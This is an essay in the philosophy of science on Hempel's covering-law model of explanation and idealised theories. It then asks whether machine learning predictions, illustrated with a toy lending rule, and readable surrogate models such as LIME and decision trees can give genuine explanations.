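Psychologists, sociologists and economists often work with what Hempel calls theoretical models. A theoretical model relates several characteristics of the phenomenon it represents, often by mathematical functions, and at least some of these characteristics can be observed or measured. Researchers can therefore deduce consequences from the model, test them, and use the model in D-N or I-S explanations. Some models contain no numbers. For example, one hypothesis in Miller's model of conflict behaviour is that the tendency to approach a goal gets stronger as the subject gets nearer to it.

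Hempel suggests that people call these theories "models" because of their limitations. A model may leave out factors known to be relevant, as when an economist assumes that buyers are strictly rational. It may oversimplify the relations between the factors it does include, to keep the mathematics manageable. It may also cover very few cases, such as choices between a handful of trivial bets in a laboratory. Hempel points out that theories in physics have similar limitations, and he concludes that such a model can still be "potentially explanatory". But he adds that the limitations may "severely restrict the actual explanatory and predictive value" of the model.

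Narrow scope is a less serious limitation than falsehood, because a theory with narrow scope can still be true. A true law about small bets in a laboratory can explain how someone bet there, even though it cannot explain why she bought a house. Even the discarded phlogiston theory gave potential explanations, so anyone who thinks that the theory of point molecules, which is also false, gives more than that has to say why.

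### Ideal types and wider theories

Hempel gave part of an answer in 1952, in an essay on the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types". An ideal type exaggerates certain features of real cases so much that nothing real fits it exactly. Weber called it a utopia and thought that comparing real events with it could help explain some aspects of those events. Hempel found this suggestive but imprecise. He compared ideal types with idealisations in physics, such as the ideal gas, which follow from a wider theory as special or limiting cases. The wider theory also covers non-ideal gases, so physicists can use it to work out how far a real gas will depart from the ideal.

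Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, uses the ideal gas law to show how this works. For one mole of gas, with pressure p, volume V and absolute temperature T:

```
pV = RT                        ideal gas law (R is a constant)
(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT         van der Waals' law
```

In van der Waals' law, the term a stands for the attraction between molecules and b for their size. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, with the standard values of a and b, the two laws give pressures that differ by less than 0.5 per cent in a volume of 25 litres. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and van der Waals' law about 40. Van der Waals' law is also an approximation, but it is good enough to show that the ideal gas law works well for thin gases and badly for dense ones.

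Hempel thought that the economist's model of the rational buyer lacked this kind of support, because no wider theory of human behaviour implied its assumptions as a special case and also covered buyers who are tired, misinformed or generous. Without such a theory, an economist can blame every failed prediction on irrational buyers, and no observation will count against the model.

### Galileo's law as an approximation

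Hempel notes that Newton's theory strictly contradicts Galileo's law, even though textbooks say it explains the law. According to Galileo's law, a freely falling body accelerates at a constant rate. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration increases as the body nears the ground, because gravity gets stronger.

The size of the disagreement is easy to calculate. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the centre of the earth, which is about 6,371 kilometres below the surface. For a ball dropped from 100 metres:

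```
gravity at the ground         6,371,100 ²
----------------------   =   (---------)    ≈  1.00003
gravity at 100 metres         6,371,000
```

Gravity therefore increases by about 3 parts in 100,000 during the fall. If it is 9.81 metres per second squared at the ground, Galileo's law gives a fall of √(2 × 100 / 9.81), or about 4.515 seconds. On Newton's theory the ball's acceleration is below this value until it lands, but by no more than about 3 parts in 100,000, so the fall takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second longer. At a height of 400 kilometres, gravity is about 11 per cent weaker than at the ground, so Galileo's law would be inaccurate for a fall from there.

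Galileo's law is strictly false, so nobody can explain why it is true. Newton's theory does explain why bodies that fall a short distance near the ground obey it almost exactly. Hempel calls this an "approximative" D-N explanation. The deduction is exact, and only its conclusion is approximate. The same deduction explains why Galileo's law passed its early tests, which all involved short falls.

Newton's theory corrects Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the same way. Kepler's third law states that the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its average distance from the sun is the same for every planet. Newton's theory implies that this ratio also depends slightly on the planet's mass. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so its ratio is about 0.1 per cent smaller than that of a very light planet. Ladyman gives the related example that the planets' pull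 on the sun and on each other makes Kepler's exact ellipses impossible. Karl Popper remarked of Galileo's and Kepler's laws that Newton's theory "corrects them while explaining them".

In these examples the simplified law is what needs explaining. It is harder to see how such a law could do the explaining, such as how Galileo's law could explain why the ball took about four and a half seconds to land. As Galileo stated it, the law is a false premise. But Newton's theory supports the weaker law that a body falling freely through the last 100 metres above the ground accelerates at a rate that is constant to within about 3 parts in 100,000. Together with the height and the strength of gravity at the ground, this law implies that the ball takes about 4.515 seconds, with an error of less than a ten-thousandth of a second. It can therefore explain the time, but only to that precision.

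### Nowak's objection

The philosopher Leszek Nowak objected in 1971 that if physicists may correct a simplified theory only with a wider theory that is true, they may have none to use. Newton's theory is itself an idealisation, because it treats the speed of light as infinite.

Nowak proposed stating the hidden assumptions, as in "If a = 0 and b = 0, then pV = RT", then removing them one at a time until the law is close enough to reality. Niiniluoto objects that Nowak read such a sentence as true merely because its "if" part is false, which would also make "If a = 0 and b = 0, then pV = 7RT" true. Niiniluoto instead reads the sentence as a claim about how a gas would behave if its molecules had no size and did not attract one another. On that reading, it is informative and may well be true.

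However, the new sentence, though it may be true, cannot explain the pressure of a real gas, because no real gas meets its condition. The plain law pV = RT implies a pressure for the carbon dioxide in a tank, but it is false. A third version avoids both problems by stating that if a and b are below certain small values, then pV is approximately RT. Once it also specifies a minimum volume and how close the approximation must be, it can be true and apply to real carbon dioxide.

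Stating the margin also answers Nowak's point about Newton. For a ball falling near the earth, Einstein's theory changes Newton's results by something like one part in a billion, which is far too small to affect the claim that the acceleration is constant to within about 3 parts in 100,000. That claim remains true even though physicists have replaced the theory they first derived it from. Nowak was right that scientists may never reach a theory without idealisations, but a law with a stated margin can be true even if they never do.

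### Cartwright's simulacrum account

Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that the most basic laws of physics are false in a way that small corrections cannot fix. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. If this is meant as the force the bodies actually undergo, it is badly wrong for charged bodies. The electrical attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times their gravitational attraction. A physicist can restrict the law to bodies on which no other force acts, but then it applies to hardly anything. Cartwright concluded that basic laws have broad explanatory power only when read in a way that makes them false. She had more confidence in the laws of applied physics, which describe how particular kinds of things behave.

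The usual reply is that the law of gravitation describes one part of the total force, other laws describe the other parts, and adding them gives the motion. Cartwright answered that only the total force is real and that its parts belong to the calculation. Even if she is right, physicists who know all the relevant forces can state a true law about the total force in a given kind of situation and deduce the motion from it. Her argument is stronger for situations where nobody knows how to combine the influences.

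Cartwright's alternative was the simulacrum account of explanation. On this account, a physicist explains something with a basic theory by constructing a model that fits the theory, such as a pendulum with a weightless string and no friction. The theory's laws are exactly true of the pendulum in the model. The real pendulum only resembles it, so Cartwright calls the model a simulacrum, or mere likeness.

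She made an exception for causal explanations. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, had challenged anyone to show why an explanation must be true just because what it explains is true. Nordmann (2008) quotes her answer that "in causal explanations truth is essential to explanatory success", and that this holds only for causal explanations. For example, someone who blames a plant's death on waterlogged soil has not explained it if the soil was dry.

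The simulacrum account describes a good deal of scientific practice, but it does not supply the deduction that a covering-law account requires. If the laws are true only of the pendulum in the model, they imply only how that pendulum swings. Similarly, laws about water in a pipe do not by themselves imply anything about current in a wire. To deduce anything about a real pendulum, the physicist needs a further premise, for example that real pendulums with light strings and heavy bobs match the model's timing to within one per cent for the first few swings. That premise is itself a law about real pendulums, so the explanation can rely on it directly.

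### Elgin and Sober on harmless idealisations

Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober defended idealised explanations against Cartwright in 2002. Their main example, as *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* recounts, was the optimality model in evolutionary biology. To explain a trait, a biologist calculates which version of it natural selection would favour, ignoring other influences such as chance. Elgin and Sober define an idealised causal model as one that correctly describes some of the causes at work and falsely assumes that others are absent. The idealisations are harmless "if correcting them wouldn't make much difference" to the predicted result.

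Whether an idealisation is harmless depends on the case. Galileo's law ignores the air as well as the change in gravity. A rough calculation with the standard formula for air resistance shows that an iron ball 10 centimetres across takes about 4.55 seconds to fall 100 metres, so ignoring the air causes an error of only about one per cent. A table-tennis ball would take about 12 seconds, so ignoring the air would cause a large error.

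Whether a simplified or false theory can explain also depends on what needs explaining. Galileo's law is accurate enough to explain why the iron ball landed after four seconds and before five, but it cannot explain why the ball landed 0.04 seconds later than it would have in a vacuum, because that explanation has to mention the air. According to Niiniluoto, the philosopher Frank Hindriks argues that false models are often useful for questions of this kind. Galileo's law gives the fall time without air, and the corrected theory explains why the actual time was longer.

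Elgin and Sober's reply shows that false assumptions don't always spoil an explanation. But nobody can apply their criterion without some idea of how much correcting the assumption would change the result. Physicists can calculate the effect of air on a falling ball, but a biologist who has no estimate of how much chance affected a trait doesn't know whether ignoring it was harmless.

Niiniluoto goes further by changing the truth condition itself. He proposes that an explanans need only be truthlike, that is, informative and close to the truth as a whole, and that it must imply the explanandum at least approximately. This fits how scientists talk about their best theories, but it requires a measure of how close a whole theory is to the truth and a threshold for how close is enough. Stating the margin in the premise keeps Hempel's stricter condition and gives the same verdict on falling balls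 and thin gases.

The two approaches may differ over idealisations that nobody can remove. One of Robert Batterman's examples is boiling. The standard theory yields a perfectly sharp change from liquid to vapour only if the water contains infinitely many molecules, whereas a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵. Batterman argues that physicists cannot derive the sharp change without assuming infinitely many molecules. Niiniluoto replies that the theory as a whole may still be truthlike. On the stricter view, the theory explains boiling only if physicists can also show that a finite number of molecules this large gives nearly the same result. The theory would then explain a change too abrupt to distinguish from a perfectly sharp one, which is all that anyone has observed.

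### Provisos

Late in his career, Hempel raised a problem that affects even explanations with no obvious idealisation. He argued that D-N explanations are not valid deductions as they stand, because they rely on unstated conditions that he called provisos. He presented this argument in talks from about the late 1970s and published it in *Provisoes* (1988). *Hempel and the Problem of Provisos* reports that many in his audiences marvelled at how systematically he was questioning his own earlier work.

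Lange (1993) points out that the usual law of thermal expansion can fail for a heated copper rod if someone is hammering it inward at one end. So the law that copper rods lengthen when heated is false as stated, and its users must be assuming that nothing of that kind is happening.

Lange puts the problem as a dilemma, which Earman and Roberts quote. Taken literally, many laws state a relation that does not hold. If one adds "provided that other relevant factors are absent", the result seems to state no relation at all, because nobody has specified the other factors. At worst, the qualified law is empty, as in "copper rods lengthen when heated, except when they don't".

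One solution is to move the proviso from the law to the particular facts. The explanation of the rod's lengthening would then include the statement that nothing was pushing or pulling on the rod. The law would describe how hot copper behaves under those conditions, and the deduction would be valid again. This works because engineers know what stress is and can detect it without first checking whether the rod lengthened. Excluding every possible influence is harder. A theory of heat has no terms for hammers or magnets, so a complete proviso has to use terms from outside the theory.

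If nothing interfered with the rod, the premise that nothing interfered is true, even if nobody could check every possibility. Being unable to check makes the explanation less certain, but the explanation can still be true. The problem is more serious in fields where people recognise an interfering factor only when the law fails. An economist who adds "unless buyers behave irrationally", and counts buyers as irrational whenever the prediction fails, has added an empty condition.

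Provisos also make simplified theories look less unusual. The law about copper needs a condition about hammers, much as Galileo's law needs one about air. Earman and Roberts reject the further claim that the basic laws of physics need such conditions. Even if they are right, most laws that people use in everyday explanations are not basic laws of physics.

### A test for simplified theories

The truth condition doesn't rule out simplified theories, but it does rule out using them without saying how far they can be trusted. A simplified theory can enter a covering-law explanation if it meets three conditions:

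1. It describes the system whose behaviour needs explaining, and what it says about that system is right to within a stated margin.
2. It states the range of cases to which it applies, in terms that people can check without first seeing whether its prediction came true.
3. Its error within that range is known from measurement or can be derived from a wider theory, and is small enough for the question at hand.

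A theory that meets these conditions can be rewritten as a true law with a margin of error, and the explanandum then follows from that law and the particular facts.

Accurate predictions alone do not make a false theory explanatory. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions in the sky fairly well, and later astronomers could measure its errors. But no reasonable margin of error would make it true that the planets circle a stationary earth. At most, we could keep a law about where the planets appear in the sky, and that law would not include the machinery Ptolemy proposed.

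Measured errors also have to support a law. If engineers have tested the ideal gas law on carbon dioxide at many pressures, and have reason to expect the same errors in untested tanks, they can use it with a margin of error. Hempel would not count a record of its errors in 50 particular tanks as a law, because it only summarizes those cases.

By this test, Galileo's law can help explain how an iron ball falls, but not how a table-tennis ball falls unless someone corrects for air resistance. A model of rational buyers may also pass the test for one kind of market, if economists can identify such markets in advance and know how far their buyers depart from the model. It fails as a general theory of buying if nobody can say where it applies or how wrong it is likely to be.

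## Can a machine learning prediction have a covering-law explanation at all?

A machine learning model is a program containing numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit past data. A neural network passes its input through several layers of simple units, and most of its numbers are weights, which set how strongly each unit affects units in the next layer. A surrogate model approximates such a model, so if the exact model, written out in full, could not explain its own predictions, no surrogate could explain them either.

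### The lender's rule

Suppose a lender gives each applicant two scores, one for income and one for repayment history. Both are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The lender has trained a model on its past loans, and the trained model multiplies the two scores and approves the loan if the product is at least 20. There are 100 possible pairs of scores, of which 58 lead to approval and 42 to refusal. One applicant scores 4 on both, or (4,4) for short. Her product is 16, so the lender refuses her. The D-N argument is:

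```
L     Whenever the product of an applicant's two scores is
      below 20, the lender's model outputs "refuse".
C1    This applicant's income score is 4.
C2    Her repayment score is 4.
---------------------------------------------------------
E     The model outputs "refuse" for this applicant.
```

Since 4 × 4 = 16, the conclusion follows. The argument needs L, because the two scores alone imply nothing about the model's output. The premises are true by stipulation. So the argument meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions if L is a law. Real models can contain millions of weights, which raises the question of whether an argument can be too complicated to explain anything.

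### Explanation by complete description

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that philosophers' existing accounts of explanation, including Hempel's, apply to neural networks just as they do to anything else. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The image enters the network as a set of numbers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer gives a probability for each density class.

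To explain why the network classified an image as dense, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight, every connection between units, and the numbers that encode the image. They can then deduce the classification from these facts and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class.

Nobody could take in such a list, but Erasmus and colleagues do not think this matters. They defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that making an explanation more complex never makes the phenomenon less explainable. Suppose a steel bearing rolls across a table because someone has put a magnet near it. A short explanation cites the law that magnets attract iron and steel. A longer one replaces this law with several more detailed laws that together imply it, and adds the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The longer argument is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction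 from laws. Erasmus and colleagues say that complexity reduces understanding, which depends partly on the person. They conclude that making a network more complex to improve its accuracy may make it less understandable, but not less explainable.

This matches Hempel's distinction between explaining an event and satisfying a listener. The thesis is also correct for D-N explanations, because adding true premises to a valid deduction cannot make it invalid. It is less convincing for I-S explanations. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a new premise can lower the probability of the explanandum, but say this only makes the explanation less successful. Hempel would not count it as an explanation at all if the probability were no longer close to 1, as with Jones's resistant infection.

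Even for D-N explanations, the thesis shows only that complexity is no obstacle, not that a description of a network contains a law.

### Opaque and unverifiable weights

In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), Páez replies that calling opaque systems scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if an "explanation" is just whatever produced the prediction, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the prediction.

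One of Páez's reasons is that nobody can make sense of the connection between the weights of an opaque network and the features of its input. The layers apply non-linear functions, so the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. The lender's rule has this property on a small scale. Raising the income score from 4 to 5 turns a refusal into an approval if the repayment score is 4, but changes nothing if the repayment score is 3 or 10. The refusal of the (4,4) applicant still follows from the rule. A D-N explanation has to imply the explanandum, but it doesn't have to assign each feature a separate contribution. Páez adds that no single lawlike statement could express the relationship between a network's inputs and its output, but Hempel's schema allows any number of laws.

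Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, so nobody can know that an explanation listing them is true. He bases this on the problem of identifiability. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its adjustable numbers, and neural networks often are not. To see why, suppose the lender's model has three such numbers, u, v and t:

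```
approve if   (u × income score) × (v × repayment score)  ≥  t

u = 1,  v = 1,  t = 20      the lender's rule
u = 2,  v = 3,  t = 120     the same decisions, since both sides
                            are six times as large
```

No record of the lender's decisions, however long, could show which setting the lender uses, but an employee can open the file and read the setting. Likewise, non-identifiability limits what people can learn about a large network's weights from data, but the network's owner can read the weights directly. The owner can also inspect the middle layers, which engineers call "hidden" because they are neither the input nor the output.

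The refused applicant has no access to the file, so she cannot check an explanation that lists the weights. That explanation may still be true, because the truth condition does not require everyone to be able to verify the premises. She doesn't need the weights for the argument about the lender's rule, because the rule is the same on either setting.

Páez also doubts that a network's inputs determine its outputs, because the same features may not produce the same prediction every time. This can happen if a company retrains its model or if the program makes random choices. But a trained network with fixed weights and no random step always gives the same output for the same input, and Páez relies on this when he discusses statistical explanations. If the program uses random numbers, an explanation of its output can include those numbers among the particular facts.

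### Is there a law in a trained model?

A more serious objection is that a trained model contains nothing general. Páez describes it as a conjunction of singular sentences about weights, and Hempel denied that such a conjunction can serve as a law. Erasmus and colleagues include the weights among their law-like premises. Páez is right to object, because "this weight is 0.27" is a singular sentence, like "this rod is copper", and not a law.

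However, the weights can be listed with the particular facts instead, leaving the general rules of computation to serve as the law:

```
L     Whenever a working computer runs a program of this type with
      numbers u, v and t on scores a and b, it outputs "refuse"
      if (u × a) × (v × b) is below t.
C1    The lender's computer is working and runs such a program.
C2    In that program, u = 1, v = 1 and t = 20.
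C3    This applicant's scores are a = 4 and b = 4.
-------------------------------------------------------------------
E     The lender's computer outputs "refuse" for this applicant.
```

This version of L doesn't mention the lender or the applicant. It covers any computer that runs a program of this type, whatever weights its owner has chosen. It also supports counterfactuals. If u had been 2, the applicant's product would have been 32 and she would have got the loan.

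The lender's original rule, that its model refuses everyone whose product is below 20, now follows from L and the particular facts C1 and C2. Hempel and Oppenheim likewise count the earth's mass and radius as particular facts in deriving Galileo's law from Newton's. The lender's rule is therefore a derivative law, like the statement about the ice cubes in a refrigerator.

The rule is general, even though it covers only 100 pairs of scores and the lender could replace it with a table of 100 lines. Each line would apply to everyone with those scores, including people who have not applied yet and people who never will. The line for (4,4) would mean that any applicant with those scores is refused, and no list of statements about named people is equivalent to that. By contrast, a record of past decisions, such as Ann's refusal and Ben's approval, is a finite summary in Hempel's sense, even if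 it includes one person for every pair of scores. The record alone gives no reason to think that Ann would have got the loan with a higher score.

Páez has two further reasons for denying that a trained model is lawlike. It serves only one purpose, and its features often do not correspond to natural kinds, such as chemical elements, that exist independently of the data. He thinks AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably an exception. These points show that a rule about one model is not a fundamental law, but Hempel did not require an explanation to use only fundamental laws. A thermostat is also built for one purpose, and Hempel accepted that how thermostats work can explain why a house was cold.

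### Empirical law or mathematics?

It is harder to decide whether the rules of computation are empirical laws. The fact that 4 × 4 is less than 20 does not depend on how the world happens to be. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that a machine learning system is an abstract mathematical object. Many computers can run the same model, and the model sets the standard of correctness for all of them. If a faulty chip produced "approve" for the (4,4) applicant, the computer would have malfunctioned, but the model would not have changed. Buijsman concludes that, strictly speaking, there are no causes inside the model, and that its outputs need a mathematical explanation.

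This answer suits the question of why the lender's function assigns "refuse" to the pair (4,4). A short calculation settles that question, and no experiment could refute it. Hempel and Oppenheim required the explanans to have empirical content, so the calculation alone is not an explanation on their account.

But someone who asks why the lender's computer printed a refusal last Tuesday is asking about an event. Explaining it requires a premise about how physical machines behave, which arithmetic alone does not supply. L is such a premise because it is about working computers. Engineers have reasons to believe it from the physics of circuits and long experience. The multiplication is then one step in the deduction, as it is when a physicist calculates how long a ball takes to fall.

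The word "working" in L is a proviso, like the condition that nobody is hammering a heated copper rod. If it meant only that the computer outputs whatever the program specifies, L would have no empirical content. The proviso avoids this if technicians can test the memory and processor without looking at the loan decision. So a prediction can have a D-N explanation when the explanandum is the output of an actual computer, though not when it is a fact about an abstract function.

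Buijsman also addresses a weakness of the D-N schema that the lender example illustrates. Suppose we know the lender's rule and know that the lender refused an applicant with an income score of 4. It follows that her repayment score is at most 4. The argument is valid and uses a law, but the refusal does not explain her repayment history, just as a flagpole's shadow does not explain its height.

Some philosophers have tried to find the missing direction in counterfactuals. The inputs determine the output, but many different changes to the inputs could produce a given change in the output. Buijsman doubts that this is enough, because programmers have tools that calculate the smallest change in the input that would reverse a decision. For the (4,4) applicant, (5,4) and (4,5) are equally close, but a lender that treats income as harder to change would rank (4,5) first. He relies instead on the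 fact that any computer must read the scores before it can calculate the output, and that changing the output afterwards does not change the scores. This gives the right verdict, but it depends on causal order in actual computers, which is not part of Hempel's schema.

### Why a model is accurate

Erasmus and colleagues use I-S explanation to account for something different, the accuracy of a network. In clinical use, the mammogram network sorted images into four categories and agreed with expert assessments on 90 per cent of them. Erasmus and colleagues propose to explain this level of agreement by treating details of the training process as statistical laws and the nature of the training data as particular facts.

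Páez objects that nobody has shown how details of training could become statistical laws, and that Hempel meant I-S explanations for individual facts. Researchers could answer both points if they knew, for example, that nearly all networks of this design, trained in this way on a certain number of similar images, agree with experts at least 85 per cent of the time. That law could then explain the individual fact that this network does so. But one successful network cannot establish such a law, so researchers would have to train many networks or derive the law from a theory of learning.

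An I-S explanation of a single classification is much less promising. Suppose the network labels as dense nine in ten of the images that experts consider dense, and experts consider this image dense. One might infer that the network would very probably label it dense. For Páez, this inference shows only that the model is reliable and does not explain how it reached the prediction. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity also counts against the inference. The image belongs to the narrower class of images with the same pixels, and if we know that the network always gives identical images the same label, we know that the probability in that class is either 0 or 1, not 0.9. The statistical argument therefore fails, and explaining the classification requires the network's weights and the image's pixels.

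### Explaining a prediction and explaining a model

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, recommends stating which part of machine learning needs explaining and which parts explain it. In the lender example, one could ask why the model refused this applicant, why it refuses everyone whose product is below 20, or why training produced a model with that rule. The first two questions can be answered from the finished model, but an answer to the third has to mention the past loans and the training procedure. Buijsman gives a real example of explanation by training data. Some facial recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin, and researchers traced this to data sets that consisted mainly of lighter-skinned faces. Making the data more representative reduced the gap significantly.

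The lender's rule may predict who will repay a loan, but it explains only the lender's decisions, not why an applicant would fail to repay. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, discusses this kind of question, about why the predicted event happens, using networks that forecast the weather. Explaining the weather with a forecast requires the premise that the atmosphere behaves as the network's function specifies. Beisbart argues that scientists usually cannot tell whether that premise contains a law of nature. Explaining why the network produced the forecast doesn't require the premise, and the explanation would be just as good if the forecast were wrong.

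The covering-law account is also less complete for a whole model than for a single prediction. Páez points out that a model, which covers indefinitely many inputs, resembles a law more than an event. Hempel and Oppenheim gave examples of explanations of laws, but they admitted in a footnote that such explanations present "peculiar problems for which we can offer no solution at present". For example, Kepler's laws follow from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law about gases, but this derivation does not explain them. Newton's theory does explain them, because its laws are more comprehensive, but Hempel and Oppenheim had no general test for comprehensiveness. Salmon notes that Hempel's 1965 essay did not try to give an account of how laws are explained either.

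This gap affects any claim to have explained the lender's rule as a whole, though not the explanation of one applicant's refusal. Someone could deduce the rule from the rule itself combined with Ohm's law, but that would explain nothing. Deducing it from the program and its weights seems much better, because the law about such programs also covers other lenders with other weights. But this judgement rests on the resemblance to the case of Newton and Galileo, not on a criterion from Hempel.

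Some general facts about models have mathematical explanations that don't require listing the models' weights. Buijsman's example is a theorem about tests that estimate the risk of carrying a disease. If more women than men are carriers, any such test has, except in special cases, at least one of three defects: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, it gives higher average risks to healthy people of one sex, or it gives higher average risks to carriers of one sex. The theorem explains why developers keep failing to remove all three defects at once, whatever model they train.

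In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya (2022) grants that artificial neural networks (ANNs) have D-N explanations, but argues that complexity does count against explanation on Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. For Kitcher, scientists explain by deriving many kinds of phenomena from a few argument patterns, which are templates with blanks. Newton's template, filled in with masses and positions, gives the motions of planets, projectiles and tides. According to Prasetya, the mammogram network needs a huge number of premises and yields conclusions only about breast tissue, so it is not explainable in Kitcher's sense.

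Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation that unifies little is still an explanation, only a less impressive one. This is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's view that only arguments in the set that unifies best are explanations. They also point out that machine learning has its own unifying patterns. For example, the mammogram network's 18-layer design can also sort ordinary pictures into more than 1,000 categories. This second reply is stronger if the weights count as particular facts, because they would then fill blanks in a template, as the masses of the planets do in Newton's theory. The template would consist of a few operations that the computer repeats many times. A larger network of the same kind would have more blanks to fill but would not need a new template.

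## Does a surrogate model explain the prediction it imitates?

The list of weights that explains a large network's output is too long for anyone to read, so engineers often fit a readable surrogate to the outputs of the network, called the target model, and present the surrogate as the explanation. The surrogate's fidelity is how often, or how closely, its outputs match the target's. Engineers who run slow physical simulations also use "surrogate" for a fast emulator of the simulation, which may be unreadable. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two meanings in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. This section concerns only the readable kind.

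### Fitting a surrogate to one prediction

The best-known method for a single prediction is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. "Model-agnostic" means that the method uses only the target's outputs and never its weights. One of their target models sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To account for its output on one post, LIME works as follows:

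1. It describes the post in terms a person can read, here a list of the words it contains.
2. It makes many variants of the post by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the target model on each variant and records the probability of, say, "atheism".
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original post.
5. It fits a linear model to these probabilities, using only a few words. Errors on heavily weighted variants count most.

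The result is a short list of words, each with a number for how much its presence raises or lowers the probability. In symbols, if f is the target model, x the original input and G a family of simple models, LIME looks for

```
the g in G that minimises    L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²      summed over the variants z
π(z)       = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. D is the distance between a variant and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. For text, LIME sets Ω to infinity for any model that uses more than a chosen number of words, which rules those models out.

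The newsgroup model classified 94 per cent of unseen posts correctly, but the words that LIME listed for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. LIME had helped to find a fault that the accuracy figure did not show.

Loan applications are harder to vary than posts, because LIME can delete a word from a post but can't delete an applicant's income. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that one can only compare a salary with another salary, and it is unclear which. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, describe how LIME handles such data. It sorts numbers into ranges and estimates the effect of being inside the applicant's range instead of outside it. To run the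 target model, it must then turn each range back into a number, which it draws at random. This is one reason its explanations can change from run to run.

The lender's two scores are simple enough to use directly. Take the refused applicant, who scores 4 for income and 4 for repayment history, and the eight other pairs in which neither score differs from hers by more than one point. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The lender, which requires a product of at least 20, approves (4,5), (5,4) and (5,5) and refuses the other six. Give (4,4) a weight of 1, the four pairs that differ in one score a weight of 1/2, and the four that differ in both a weight of 1/4. The best linear fit is

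```
g = 0.3125 + 0.375 × (income score + repayment score − 8)
```

The surrogate approves when g is at least one half. Since g is 0.3125 when the two scores sum to 8 and 0.6875 when they sum to 9, the surrogate approves when the sum is at least 9. It matches the lender's decisions on all nine pairs.

### Fitting a surrogate to the whole model

A global surrogate has to match the target model everywhere. It is often a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an output. Engineers run the target on many inputs and train the tree on the target's outputs instead of the correct answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to methods such as Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN of 1995, which extracted trees from neural networks.

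For the lender, one can run the model on all 100 pairs of scores. A standard tree-fitting procedure, limited to two tests per applicant, then gives:

```
income score below 4                                 refuse
income score 4 or more, repayment score below 3      refuse
income score 4 or more, repayment score 3 or more    approve
```

This tree agrees with the lender on 90 of the 100 pairs. A tree with the two scores swapped would agree equally often, because the lender treats the scores alike.

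Both kinds of surrogate are in current use. *ReasonX* (2026) demonstrates a tool that trains a tree, at most three tests deep, on a neural network's outputs and then answers questions about the tree. The tool can also build a tree from inputs near one case, but the explanations are then valid only for that case. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many modifications of LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still calls LIME widely adopted, but warns that small changes in the sampling can change its explanations significantly. Some of this newer work, including *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), replaces the linear model with a more flexible one to match the original model more closely.

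The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, names LIME alongside SHAP, a method that gives each feature a share of the credit for an output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a common version of SHAP called KernelSHAP is the same kind of local linear fit as LIME, with a particular choice of weights, so much of what holds for LIME as an explanation also holds for KernelSHAP.

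### The lender's surrogate and the four conditions

The sum rule came from nine pairs of scores near (4,4). Applied to 100 applicants, one for each possible pair, it agrees with the lender on 86. It approves the other 14, whom the lender refuses. Seven of them have the scores (1,8), (1,9), (1,10), (2,7), (2,8), (2,9) and (3,6), and the other seven have the same pairs reversed. The pair (3,6), for example, has a sum of 9 but a product of only 18.

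The rule makes two claims, one about refusals and one about approvals. Here is an argument that uses the first:

```
L     Whenever an applicant's two scores sum to 8 or less,
      the lender's model outputs "refuse".
C1    This applicant's income score is 4.
C2    Her repayment score is 4.
---------------------------------------------------------
E     The model outputs "refuse" for this applicant.
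```

Her scores sum to 8, so the conclusion follows, and it would not follow without L. Anyone who can submit applications can test L, so the premises have empirical content. L is also true, because two numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal, so scores that sum to 8 or less have a product of at most 16, which is below 20.

L follows from the lender's exact rule and counts as a law for the same reasons that rule does. So this half of the surrogate gives a D-N explanation of her refusal, at least by Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions. Those conditions do not settle whether the sum is relevant to a model that multiplies.

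The lender also approves an applicant with two scores of 5. According to the other half of the surrogate, the model approves everyone whose scores sum to at least 9. Her approval follows from this general premise, and the argument is testable and needs the premise. But the premise is false, since the lender refuses an applicant with scores of 3 and 6. The argument is therefore only a potential explanation, even though its conclusion is correct.

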